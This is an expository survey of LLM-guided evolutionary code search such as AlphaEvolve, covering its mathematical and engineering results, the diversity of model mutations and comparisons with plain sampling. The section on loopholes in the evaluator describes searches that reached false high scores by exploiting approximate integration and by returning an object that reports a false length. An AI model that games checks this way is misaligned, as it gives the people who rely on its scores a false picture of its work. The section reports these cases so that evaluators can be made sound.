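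Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix multiplication sizes. It beat the best known method on 14, matched it on 38 and did worse on 2. One of those 2 was multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 9 matrix, where it needed 108 multiplications and the best known method needed 104. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centers

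Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors can't be used until some memory is freed. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the machines for each job. Borg first determines which machines can run the job, so a poor function may waste capacity but can't cause an invalid assignment.

The evolved function is only a few lines long. Let x be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and y the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(x + y + y/x + x/y). The sum of the last two terms is 2 when x and y are equal and grows quickly as x and y diverge, so the score penalizes placements that would use up one resource while the other lies idle.

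For example, a job might need 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, x and y are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 160 GB free, x is 0.8 and y is 0.1, and the score is about −9. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 1 core and 144 GB of memory free.

The evaluator simulated Google's data centers using records of past workloads. The researchers then tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google adopted it throughout its data centers. Measurements after adoption showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Like FunSearch's bin-packing rule, the function is specialised, but its specialisation suits the workloads it actually handles.

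AlphaEvolve's results on three other projects at Google varied in importance. It sped up a piece of matrix code by 23%, which shortened the training of Gemini by 1%. This implies that the code takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a core operation of language models 32% faster on one configuration, and it removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, an improvement that other design software found independently.

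### The record on mathematical problems

On the white paper's set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in the rest. Georgiev and colleagues later collected 67 problems, including some they had tried only briefly, and reported failures as well as successes. They say AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. The table shows eight of the problems.

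| Problem | Aim | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9016 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Uncertainty principle | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
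| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | Higher | 1.5675 | 1.5080 |
| Prime number theorem, elementary bound | Higher | 0.9926 | 0.938 |

The gains vary widely in size, and several depended on help. On difference bases, AlphaEvolve could not beat the old bound until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On the second autocorrelation inequality, it first raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Another group then reached 0.9016 with a different method, and AlphaEvolve passed that result only in a longer run. The researchers made the prime number test deliberately hard by not identifying the problem in the prompt.

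The model can also match a known result by recalling it. On several classical inequalities, it proposed the known best function within one or two steps. The system found no counterexamples to open conjectures, such as Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials, but this is weak evidence about its ability because the conjectures may be true.

In most of its searches for constructions, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a good construction rather than programs that output one directly. Each candidate program started from the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. Model calls are slow, so producing one construction per call would test very few, whereas one search program can test millions. However, the final construction often comes from a series of different programs, none of which shows why it works.

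To find general formulas instead, Georgiev and colleagues asked for one program that solves a problem at every size and scored it on many sizes. These programs generalised better when the prompt showed solutions only for small sizes. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

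### Loopholes in the evaluator

A search favours any program that raises the score, even one that does so by exploiting mistakes in the evaluator. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function with certain integrals, and they let the model propose any function. In every attempt, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the evaluator's approximate integration and received an impossibly high score.

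For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the integral of a function from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of these points, so the estimate is 1, although the true integral is 0. A check for negative values at these points would also find none, although the function is negative on half the interval. Adding more points doesn't solve the problem, because a function that oscillates faster can produce the same errors.

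The remedy, in later problems, was to require candidate functions to consist of flat steps of equal width. The step heights fully determine such a function, so a candidate can't exploit its behavior between sample points, and the evaluator can compute its integrals exactly by adding up the steps. Georgiev and colleagues used step functions for the autocorrelation problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier bounds.

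Rounding errors can cause similar gaps. For the uncertainty principle, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. On a related problem about packing spheres, they needed extended precision and exact fractions to define the evaluator at all. The kissing number search used rounded arithmetic but accepted only configurations whose total error was below about 10^−20. Simple mathematical results guarantee that a configuration this close to valid can be adjusted into an exactly valid one.

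Even an exact evaluator can test only finitely many cases, but mathematicians usually want a statement about every case. One example is the search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues studied them in a three-dimensional grid with p points per side, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid.

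Two other Google systems supplied the proof. Deep Think, a reasoning model, worked out the formula and wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof then turned that argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions, the argument used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the researchers checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on the use of AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, likewise requires that either a computer or an expert verify the proof of any mathematical discovery by AI.

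Exact arithmetic does not help if the candidate program can interfere with the measurement. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, report a case in which a program returned a new type of list that gave a false length when the evaluator measured it. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the program could still affect the measurement because the evaluator relied on an object that the program had built. Converting the output to plain numbers before measuring it would close this particular loophole.

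Bäuerle and colleagues also added a second model that checks each new set-up for known kinds of loophole before the search begins. It caught many common mistakes, but new exploits still appeared during searches. Using a model to grade candidates can also create a loophole. Georgiev and colleagues report that searches exploited unreliable answers from cheap models, among other weaknesses.

### The human work of specifying a problem

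Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used AlphaEvolve over three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 per person, and published several papers on the results. In interviews, they described setting up a search as trial and error. They often began with a short description, let a model draft the starting program and evaluator, and learned from the first results what they had left out. One participant did several short runs on a problem and refined the set-up before starting runs that lasted days.

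A recurring difficulty was that the score gave too little guidance. One mathematician working on a geometric problem wanted the smallest number of flat cuts that slice every edge. Because the number of cuts is a whole number, the score didn't show whether a set of six was close to becoming a set of five. The team suggested allowing sets that miss some edges but penalizing each miss heavily. The mathematician pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges can be a very different problem from cutting all of them. A smoother score helps the search move, but it may lead towards solutions that can never become complete.

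In earlier work, Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In one search for sets of points, it found only weak constructions at first. When the researchers told it how small the best known sets were, without explaining how to build them, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that size.

Users also have to interpret the output of a search, which can be tens of thousands of programs, often more than a thousand lines long. The mathematicians in the interview study therefore mostly looked at pictures of the constructions, the underlying data and the curve of the best score. They checked whether an apparent advance was a new idea, a lucky configuration or a loophole. They also struggled to keep track of dozens of slightly different experiments.

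The participants had more support than most users would. AlphaEvolve's developers trained them and answered their questions, and the participants faced no strict limits on computing. The study therefore shows how much human work remains under good conditions, but not how people would behave if every failed set-up cost them money.

### Encryption, commercial use and computer systems

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used the system to speed up encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This encryption is slow, and an error could expose private data or corrupt the result. The prompts steered AlphaEvolve towards better implementations of existing methods rather than new cryptography. The evaluator ran each candidate on Google's TPU chips, rejected those that failed the correctness tests,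 and scored the rest by speed.

AlphaEvolve cut the time for a central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4 within 24 hours on 100 chips. It made two operations in another encryption scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats. The values ranged from 0 to 255, which the existing format could already represent exactly.

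The researchers made two important changes to the evaluator. They first scored small operations separately, but speeding up the parts did not speed up the whole calculation, so they switched to timing the whole. They also found that their tests for one logic operation missed some entries of a three-input lookup table, and extended them to check every entry. Exhaustive testing is easy for a table this small but impossible for most programs, so a person still reviews the best program before it enters the software library. Gorantala and colleagues say that automatically proving the old and new code equivalent is an unsolved problem.

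Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers supply working code and measures of its quality, and the product is especially suited to hard optimisation problems. The suggested uses include simulating molecules and planning deliveries, but the gains that Google Cloud cites in its announcement are from Google's own scheduling, Gemini training and chip design.

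In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on computer systems suits this method especially well. For example, researchers can measure a new scheduling rule's speed on a set of typical jobs, and can usually check easily that it still handles every job. Using an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the group matched or beat expert designs on most of the problems they tried, within hours and for tens of dollars or less. One evolved method for balancing work between graphics chips ran five times as fast as the best existing method.

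Cheng and colleagues also describe several limits. The approach depends on a reliable evaluator. The code of a real system is often too large to fit in a prompt, and tests on it are slow, so most searches run in a simulator. Building a simulator that is both fast and accurate is difficult for complex software such as operating systems and databases. People still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results. In the group's survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took about 42% of the time on a project, so even a search that reduced that time to zero would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

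*AIChilles* (2026) questions whether testing on typical jobs is enough, since a program that does well on average over a fixed set of jobs may do badly on others it will meet in use. The paper describes a tool that searches for valid workloads on which an evolved program has weaknesses compared with the human-written program it is meant to replace. It found such workloads for several evolved programs. These findings bear on the argument by Cheng and colleagues, because running a program reliably measures its speed only on the jobs in the test.

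## How repeated model edits move through the space of programs

AlphaEvolve's program for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices came from a chain of 15 mutations, and a selection rule chose which program the model edited at each step. Selection can hide a model's tendency to keep proposing the same few changes, because the evaluator rejects most of them and the only visible sign is slow progress. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to see where a model's edits lead on their own.

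### Chains without selection

The experiments used neutral chains, in which the model edits a program, the software accepts any valid result, and the model then edits that result. The programs steer a robot on a grid and are written in a small language. IF, WHILE and PROGN, which runs one instruction after another, control the order of events. Four sensor queries check a neighbouring cell for a wall, a hazard, a resource or empty space, and AND, OR and NOT combine the answers. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

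This program moves forward until the next cell is no longer empty. It then turns right if there is a hazard on its left, and otherwise turns left:

```
PROGN(WHILE(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD), MOVE_FORWARD),
      IF(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, TURN_LEFT))
```

To find its structural form, the software keeps the control flow and replaces every other word with its category:

```
PROGN(WHILE(PRED(DIR), ACTION),
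      IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION))
```

About 9,000 programs share this form, because each query, direction and action can vary. A chain can therefore keep producing new programs for a long time without changing their structure.

Each prompt contained the rules of the language, the current program and a one-line instruction, but no earlier programs. If the reply was invalid, the software sent it back to the model with the reason. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, ran at a temperature of 1 with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs of different sizes. This gave 150 chains of 300 accepted mutations each. For comparison, the group ran 150 chains from the same starting programs using random subtree mutation from classical genetic programming. A limit on tree depth kept these programs about as large as the model's.

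Each random chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 structural forms, while the median model chain visited about 10 forms. In 87% of the model's chains, the model visited fewer than 20 forms, so over 93% of their mutations returned to a form they had already visited. Most of the model's chains found nearly all their programs in the first 50 to 100 steps. The language's small size can't explain this, because random mutation kept finding new programs.

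Gurkan and colleagues also drew some of the chains as graphs, with an arrow for each mutation, and listed the cycles, most of which were short. In one chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. Among cycles of structural forms, the most common under the most repetitive wordings was a form followed by itself.

The prompt contains only the current program, so the model can't avoid returning to earlier ones. Suppose 95% of its edits to program A produce program B, and 95% of its edits to B produce A. Once the chain reaches either program, it alternates between them for about 20 steps on average before it leaves. The actual chains moved in a similar way, staying among a few programs for dozens of steps, then jumping to a different group and getting stuck there. A random operator spreads its probability over far more possible edits, so it seldom undoes its last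 change.

### Wording, starting program and model

To check whether these results were stable, Gurkan and colleagues reran four of the wordings, with 30 chains for each, starting from the medium-sized program. The table gives the average number of different programs and forms per chain.

| Instruction | Programs | Structural forms |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
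| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first wording, the model produced about as much variety as random mutation, so it was capable of exploring. Only a few of the 50 wordings had this effect, and it was hard to predict which. Starting from the smallest program, five instructions that asked for slight, small or minor changes each led to 4 programs, but the request for "minor but meaningful modifications" led to 41. The group recommends testing wordings on neutral chains before using them in a search.

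Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect of the starting program's size as modest, but it was large for some wordings of the instruction. When asked for "a slightly altered version", the model produced 4 programs from the smallest starting program and 221 from the largest. Those 221 programs had only 5 structural forms, so the larger program mostly gave the model more words to swap.

Variety also depended on the model. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all of the same form, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 forms. The models ranked in much the same order for all four wordings. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with reasoning.

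These comparisons are weak evidence because they rest on one chain per model and wording. In the main experiment, a single chain with the exploratory wording and the medium-sized program visited only 162 programs and 86 forms, far below the averages in the table for the same set-up.

The experiment also never ran the robots. Two programs with the same form can behave very differently, for instance if one turns left at a wall and the other drives into it. A random operator can also find hundreds of new forms that are all useless. The results may not carry over to languages such as Python, which appears far more often in models' training data. In a real search, selection could end a cycle by returning to an earlier parent, or prolong it if the programs in the cycle score well.

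### What the model changes in full searches

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied real searches with selection, scores and ordinary programming languages. They collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each on six mathematical problems in Python and ten AtCoder heuristic contest problems in C++. The runs used five models and four search frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. They stored the code, parent, prompt and score for each of the 10,672 programs so they could rerun individual steps.

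They compared each child program with its parent and checked whether the added lines had appeared earlier in the same lineage and then been removed. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had, and the share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. These lines typically came back after five iterations. One search, which placed points in a triangle, used the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992` to control how quickly a randomised optimiser settles down. The model changed the number to 0.99988, restored the original line a few iterations later, deleted it again and restored it again.

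The 30% figure probably overstates the repetition. The main text describes the returning lines as exact copies, but according to the appendix, the rate also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. The paper also doesn't compare the rate with that of random edits or of human programmers, who restore deleted lines too when a change fails. Still, as in the neutral chains, the models often went back to code they had already left, even in ordinary languages and with scores to guide them.

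Selection kept the chains short. The best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. No winning program went through the 50 to 100 successive edits after which the neutral chains levelled off. Repetition in these searches wasted calls, since most went to branches that did not lead to the best program.

Pelleriti and colleagues then had a language model sort the edits into nine types, allowing more than one label per edit. Its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was changing numerical constants, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, 1.61 times for edits that made the code more efficient, and 1.55 times for edits that replaced a core part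 of the algorithm. If 20% of other edits raise the score, these ratios correspond to improvement rates of 47%, 29% and 28%.

The result for libraries is the least reliable, because it is based on 104 edits and the library label was the only one that failed the check against human labels. In Pelleriti and colleagues' example, the parent was a three-line placeholder with no program in it, so almost any working code would have raised the score.

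To find out how much of the progress came from adjusting constants, the group took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems. A model picked out the adjustable numbers in each program, and Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, tuned them with 24 evaluations. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. The group compared 15 with the final results of the runs they came from, and 13 matched or beat those results. One run scored 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. On such problems, a search could use the model to find a good structure and an ordinary optimiser to set the numbers, much as X-evolve does when it tries combinations of the options its model has listed.

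The format of the reply also affected the kind of edit. When DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote diffs for one contest problem, 20% of the code lines it changed were previously deleted lines with new numbers. When it rewrote the whole program, the share was 2%. Diffs make replies shorter, but here they also coincided with more repetitive tuning.

Higher scores did not always mean better programs. When Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 of the contest runs on AtCoder's private tests, the final program did worse than the starting one in 9 of them.

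### Different code, same idea

A search can also repeat itself without reusing any code. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which Claude Opus 4.7 edits the code that trains or prompts a small language model, and the software keeps changes that raise a score. It measures the variety of the edits by how much their text differs and by how many groups of similar ideas appear in one-sentence descriptions of them.

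The text stayed as varied as before, but the number of groups fell by 50% to 70% on each of the four tasks. On one task, the researchers also sorted the edits into nine kinds of change, such as adjusting the learning rate. The entropy of these kinds, a measure of their variety, fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between iterations 30 and 300, roughly the drop from six equally common kinds to three. The neutral chains also produced many different programs but few structural forms.

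Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped: the number of groups still fell by 61% on average, compared with 68% at 0.7. He and colleagues had more success with two rules that act before a candidate runs. One discards an edit if its description closely resembles that of any of the last 200 accepted edits. The other favours kinds of change that have been rare lately by weighting each candidate by one divided by its kind's share of recent edits, so a kind that made up 50% of them gets a weight of 2 and one that made up 5% gets 20.

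With both rules, the number of groups fell by only 28%. The gain on the score that the loop was optimising was 1.4% smaller than without them, but more of it carried over to tests that no part of the system had used. The improvement on those tests was 67% as large as on the optimised score, compared with 41% without the rules. Some loss is expected because those tests measure related but different abilities.

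More variety therefore did not improve the optimised score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes, writing prompts and designing bin-packing rules. Models that produced more novel candidates did not achieve better final scores. Models whose children were further from their parents did worse, apparently because large changes improved on the parent less often. Distance no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for the rate of improvement.

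The best predictor of the final score was how often a search found a new best candidate. This is partly true by construction, since a score that rises more often tends to end up higher. But it also distinguishes models that score similarly, or rank in the opposite order, on single attempts. Without evolution, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 on the tasks and GPT-4o averaged 53.3, but after evolution Mistral's model scored 81.6 and GPT-4o 77.4. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good model's offspring with those of a model that improved on parent programs less often, results on route planning and bin packing got worse.

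Novelty raised the chance of a new best candidate when the population was concentrated in one region, but not when it was scattered. The searches lasted only 30 generations and the group measured only the score being optimised, so the study can't show whether variety helps in longer searches or on new tests, where He and colleagues found the benefit.

### Archives and novelty checks

Most systems try to preserve variety through the database or a filter and leave the operator unchanged. ShinkaEvolve does this in two places, one of which is parent selection. There, one of its rules multiplies a program's selection weight by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children the program already has. A program with nine children gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none.

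ShinkaEvolve also checks for near-copies. An embedding model turns each program's code into a list of numbers, and if a new program's similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, a second model judges it. In ShinkaEvolve's own tests, rejecting near-copies clearly worked better than having no check, while the second model added little. The check takes little time compared with a long evaluation, so it can save much of the evaluator's time.

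Pelleriti and colleagues nevertheless found deleted lines returning in four frameworks, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, whose archive resembles MAP-Elites. A check that compares whole programs doesn't stop a deleted line from returning in an otherwise new program. It also doesn't detect an old idea in new code, which is why He and colleagues compare descriptions of edits. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest filters that store deleted lines, or prompts that show the model what earlier edits removed, but have not tested either.

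Archives may also fail to prevent convergence that comes from the task. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in shared memory. It uses MAP-Elites within each round to keep the population varied, but over many rounds the winning programs still converged towards one general-purpose behaviour. Their code did not converge, as Gurkan and colleagues note, which is the reverse of what can happen in a neutral chain. A program that has to beat many different opponents probably needs an all-round strategy, so this convergence may be a sign that the search worked rather than a fault of the operator.

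### Controlling the size of a step

A search usually needs large changes at some times and small ones at others, and the simplest way to get them is to ask for them in the prompt. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) tries increasingly strict prompts that tell the model to change exactly x% of the code. The strictest prompt includes an explanation that the model may change only x lines of a 100-line program. Even if the model obeyed perfectly, the search would not have full control, because changing one comparison can alter everything a program does, while a long rewrite may leave its behavior the same.

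Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ES-AHD*, use the sampling temperature instead. They borrow from evolution strategies, an older family of methods that search for good lists of numbers. Such a method keeps a centre and a spread, draws new candidates around the centre, and moves the centre to the average of the best ones. Programs have no average, so in ES-AHD the model writes a short summary of what the best programs have in common, and this text serves as the centre. The temperature serves as the spread. In each generation g it changes according to

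T_g = max(T_min, (1 − δ) T_(g−1) + δ ε),

where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and ε is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Because ε averages zero, the temperature tends to fall by a fraction δ each generation until it reaches the minimum. With δ = 0.1 and a starting temperature of 1, it would average about 0.35 after ten generations. Lai and colleagues intend the random term to raise the temperature occasionally so that the search can escape a dead end. With this δ, however, later fluctuations have a standard deviation of only about 0.23, so temperatures above 0.5 would be rare.

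The method was tested on rules that build a travelling salesman tour one city at a time. The table shows average tour lengths, where shorter is better. EoH evolves a description of each program's idea along with its code, and ReEvo has the model write reflections on earlier programs.

| Method | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 4.202 | 6.555 | 9.021 |
| EoH | 4.311 | 6.697 | 9.102 |
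| ReEvo | 4.182 | 6.518 | 8.962 |
| ES-AHD | 4.125 | 6.449 | 8.91 |

ES-AHD's tours were 0.6% to 1.4% shorter than those of ReEvo, the next best method. Lai and colleagues used only one model, GLM-4-Flash, and did not test the temperature rule separately from the summaries, so either could have caused the gain. ES-AHD also did best on all 28 standard instances they tried, but the results on three of them are close to −99, apparently as a percentage difference from the best known tour. No tour can be 99% shorter than the best one, so the group probably measured distances incorrectly.

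Other evidence also suggests temperature is a weak control. The neutral chains converged at a temperature of 1, and raising the temperature made little difference in He and colleagues' experiments. ES-AHD's rule also can't work on models that don't let users set the temperature.

Siper and colleagues got much firmer control in ELMER, their trading-strategy system, by training the operator on measured step sizes. They made the training examples by damaging good strategies with random edits, then reversing the order so that each example led from a worse strategy to a better one. They labeled each example low, medium or high according to its measured step size.

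Changes to numerical parameters made up 86.4% of the trained model's edits at low strength, 35.5% at medium and 0.46% at high. At high strength, the model mostly replaced the market indicators a strategy relies on, swapped comparisons or rewrote the structure. A model trained on strength labels that were not based on measured step sizes made much the same mix of edits at every strength.

ELMER edits a strategy's description in English and then translates the result into a program. Siper and colleagues compared it with a version of the model that had the same training but edited the program directly. Over 1,000 evaluations, ELMER's searches improved somewhat faster. Hand-designed random edits did serious damage more often, with 14% of their working children losing more than one point of return relative to risk, compared with 9% of ELMER's.

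Siper and colleagues drew the step size at random for each call, so they did not test whether a search does better by starting with large steps and then taking smaller ones. They also ran no neutral chains, so they did not check whether the operator goes back and forth between the same two programs, which can happen even when its steps are the right size.

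## Evolutionary loops tested against plain sampling and against agents

An evolutionary search may gain little from building each program on an earlier one if it keeps returning to code it has already discarded. The simplest alternative is plain sampling from one fixed prompt with the same budget. The FunSearch paper compares the two on a single problem, where plain sampling did much worse. Other researchers have since repeated the test on more problems and with newer models, and reached conflicting conclusions.

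### Heuristic design with the models of 2024

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, compared plain sampling with FunSearch, EoH, ReEvo and a minimal loop of their own, (1+1)-EPS. This loop keeps only the best program so far, rather than a population. At each step, the model is shown that program and writes a new version, which replaces it if it scores higher.

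Each method had 10,000 evaluations per run. The group ran every method five times with each of seven models, from the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and tried two further models with plain sampling only. They used four problems. One was the 15-dimensional admissible set from FunSearch. Two were online bin packing, with items from a standard library of test problems (OR) or with Weibull-distributed sizes. In the fourth, the program helps a travelling salesman solver escape a tour it can't improve.

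The table shows how far the best programs fell short of the best known results, in percent. Each figure is the best of five runs, averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Admissible set | Bin packing (OR) | Bin packing (Weibull) | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 9.0 | 6.7 | 1.08 | 0.043 |
| (1+1)-EPS | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| FunSearch | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
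| EoH | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| ReEvo | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

Every loop beat plain sampling on three of the problems, but on OR bin packing EoH did no better than plain sampling. The proportional difference was largest on the travelling salesman problem, though even plain sampling came within 0.05% of the best known result there.

With GPT-3.5, raising the budget for plain sampling to 100,000 calls barely improved the best programs, and the minimal loop did better on average with only 500 calls. A stronger model didn't help plain sampling either, as the average shortfall over the four problems was 4.21% with StarCoder and 4.63% with the much stronger Claude 3 Opus. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to generate programs is not enough without a search strategy around it.

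Their results are stronger evidence for using some loop than for any particular system. The minimal loop had the best average on two of the four problems, but it was erratic, because a search that keeps only one program has no other to return to when it gets stuck. On the travelling salesman problem with GPT-4, its best run ended 0.039% short, while plain sampling's best run ended 0.014% short.

Taking the best of five runs also favors methods whose results vary a lot between runs. On the admissible set with CodeLlama 7B, the average run fell short by 9.7% with plain sampling, 10.2% with FunSearch, 10.8% with ReEvo and 14.1% with EoH. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 percentage points for plain sampling and 3.5 to 6.2 for the other three. Someone doing only one run with that model would have done better, on average, with plain sampling.

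### Two baselines without selection by score

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their first baseline is plain sampling. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs, and each prompt for the next 20 includes three chosen at random from those that ran. After ten rounds, the process starts over. The software never selects parents by score, although the prompt shows the model each program's result.

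The main test used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of model calls per method and problem. The baselines used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of that model and two cheaper Gemini models and produced 500 to 800 programs within the budget. All methods received the same prompts, which gave little advice on how to solve the problem. The last column gives AlphaEvolve's original results, for which the budget is unknown and probably much larger.

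| Problem | Aim | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
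| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

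Gideoni and colleagues report that, against ShinkaEvolve on the nine problems, sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three, while plain sampling won two, tied two and lost five. ShinkaEvolve was clearly ahead on the second autocorrelation inequality. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many samples can run in parallel.

None of the three methods came near the record on the problem of touching spheres, where mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models often write out a set of vectors directly and, at least in their first answer, don't extend known constructions. Similar results from these methods therefore don't always mean that they have reached the limit of the problem.

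The group repeated the comparison on ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, where each method wrote 50 programs. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve writes some programs as diffs, which may waste part of a small budget. Another is that it builds strictly on earlier programs and so may follow a poor idea for too long.

On ten Kaggle machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each, plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on only two. Sequential sampling did so on six. First attempts almost never ran, because the task descriptions left out details of the data, so the researchers had to add a step to both baselines in which the model reads the program's error messages and fixes it.

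### How much people settle before the search begins

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the way a person poses the problem matters more than the search method. In the uncertainty inequality, a candidate is a weighted sum of fixed polynomials multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, and the evaluator computes a bound from the weights. With four weights, all methods stopped at 0.3521. After the researchers rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors and allowed eight weights, plain sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The best earlier result that Georgiev and colleagues list is lower still, at 0.3102.

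Narrowing the space has the opposite effect. With the circles in the packing problem limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at 2.514. If a simple method and an elaborate one both reach the best score the formulation allows, their final scores can't show which searches better.

The prompt also affects results considerably. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. Both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt (2.626 and 2.621) than without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. An evolutionary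 system with a carefully refined prompt can therefore look better than a rival for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Noisy scores can make a search pick the wrong candidate. The researchers had each method design a scaffold, a fixed series of model calls, for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4.1 nano ran each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and each method kept its most accurate scaffold. On the 2025 questions, the scaffolds chosen by ShinkaEvolve, plain sampling and an earlier system called ADAS all lost more than 10 points of accuracy. A simple scaffold written by hand, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and scored higher than all of them.

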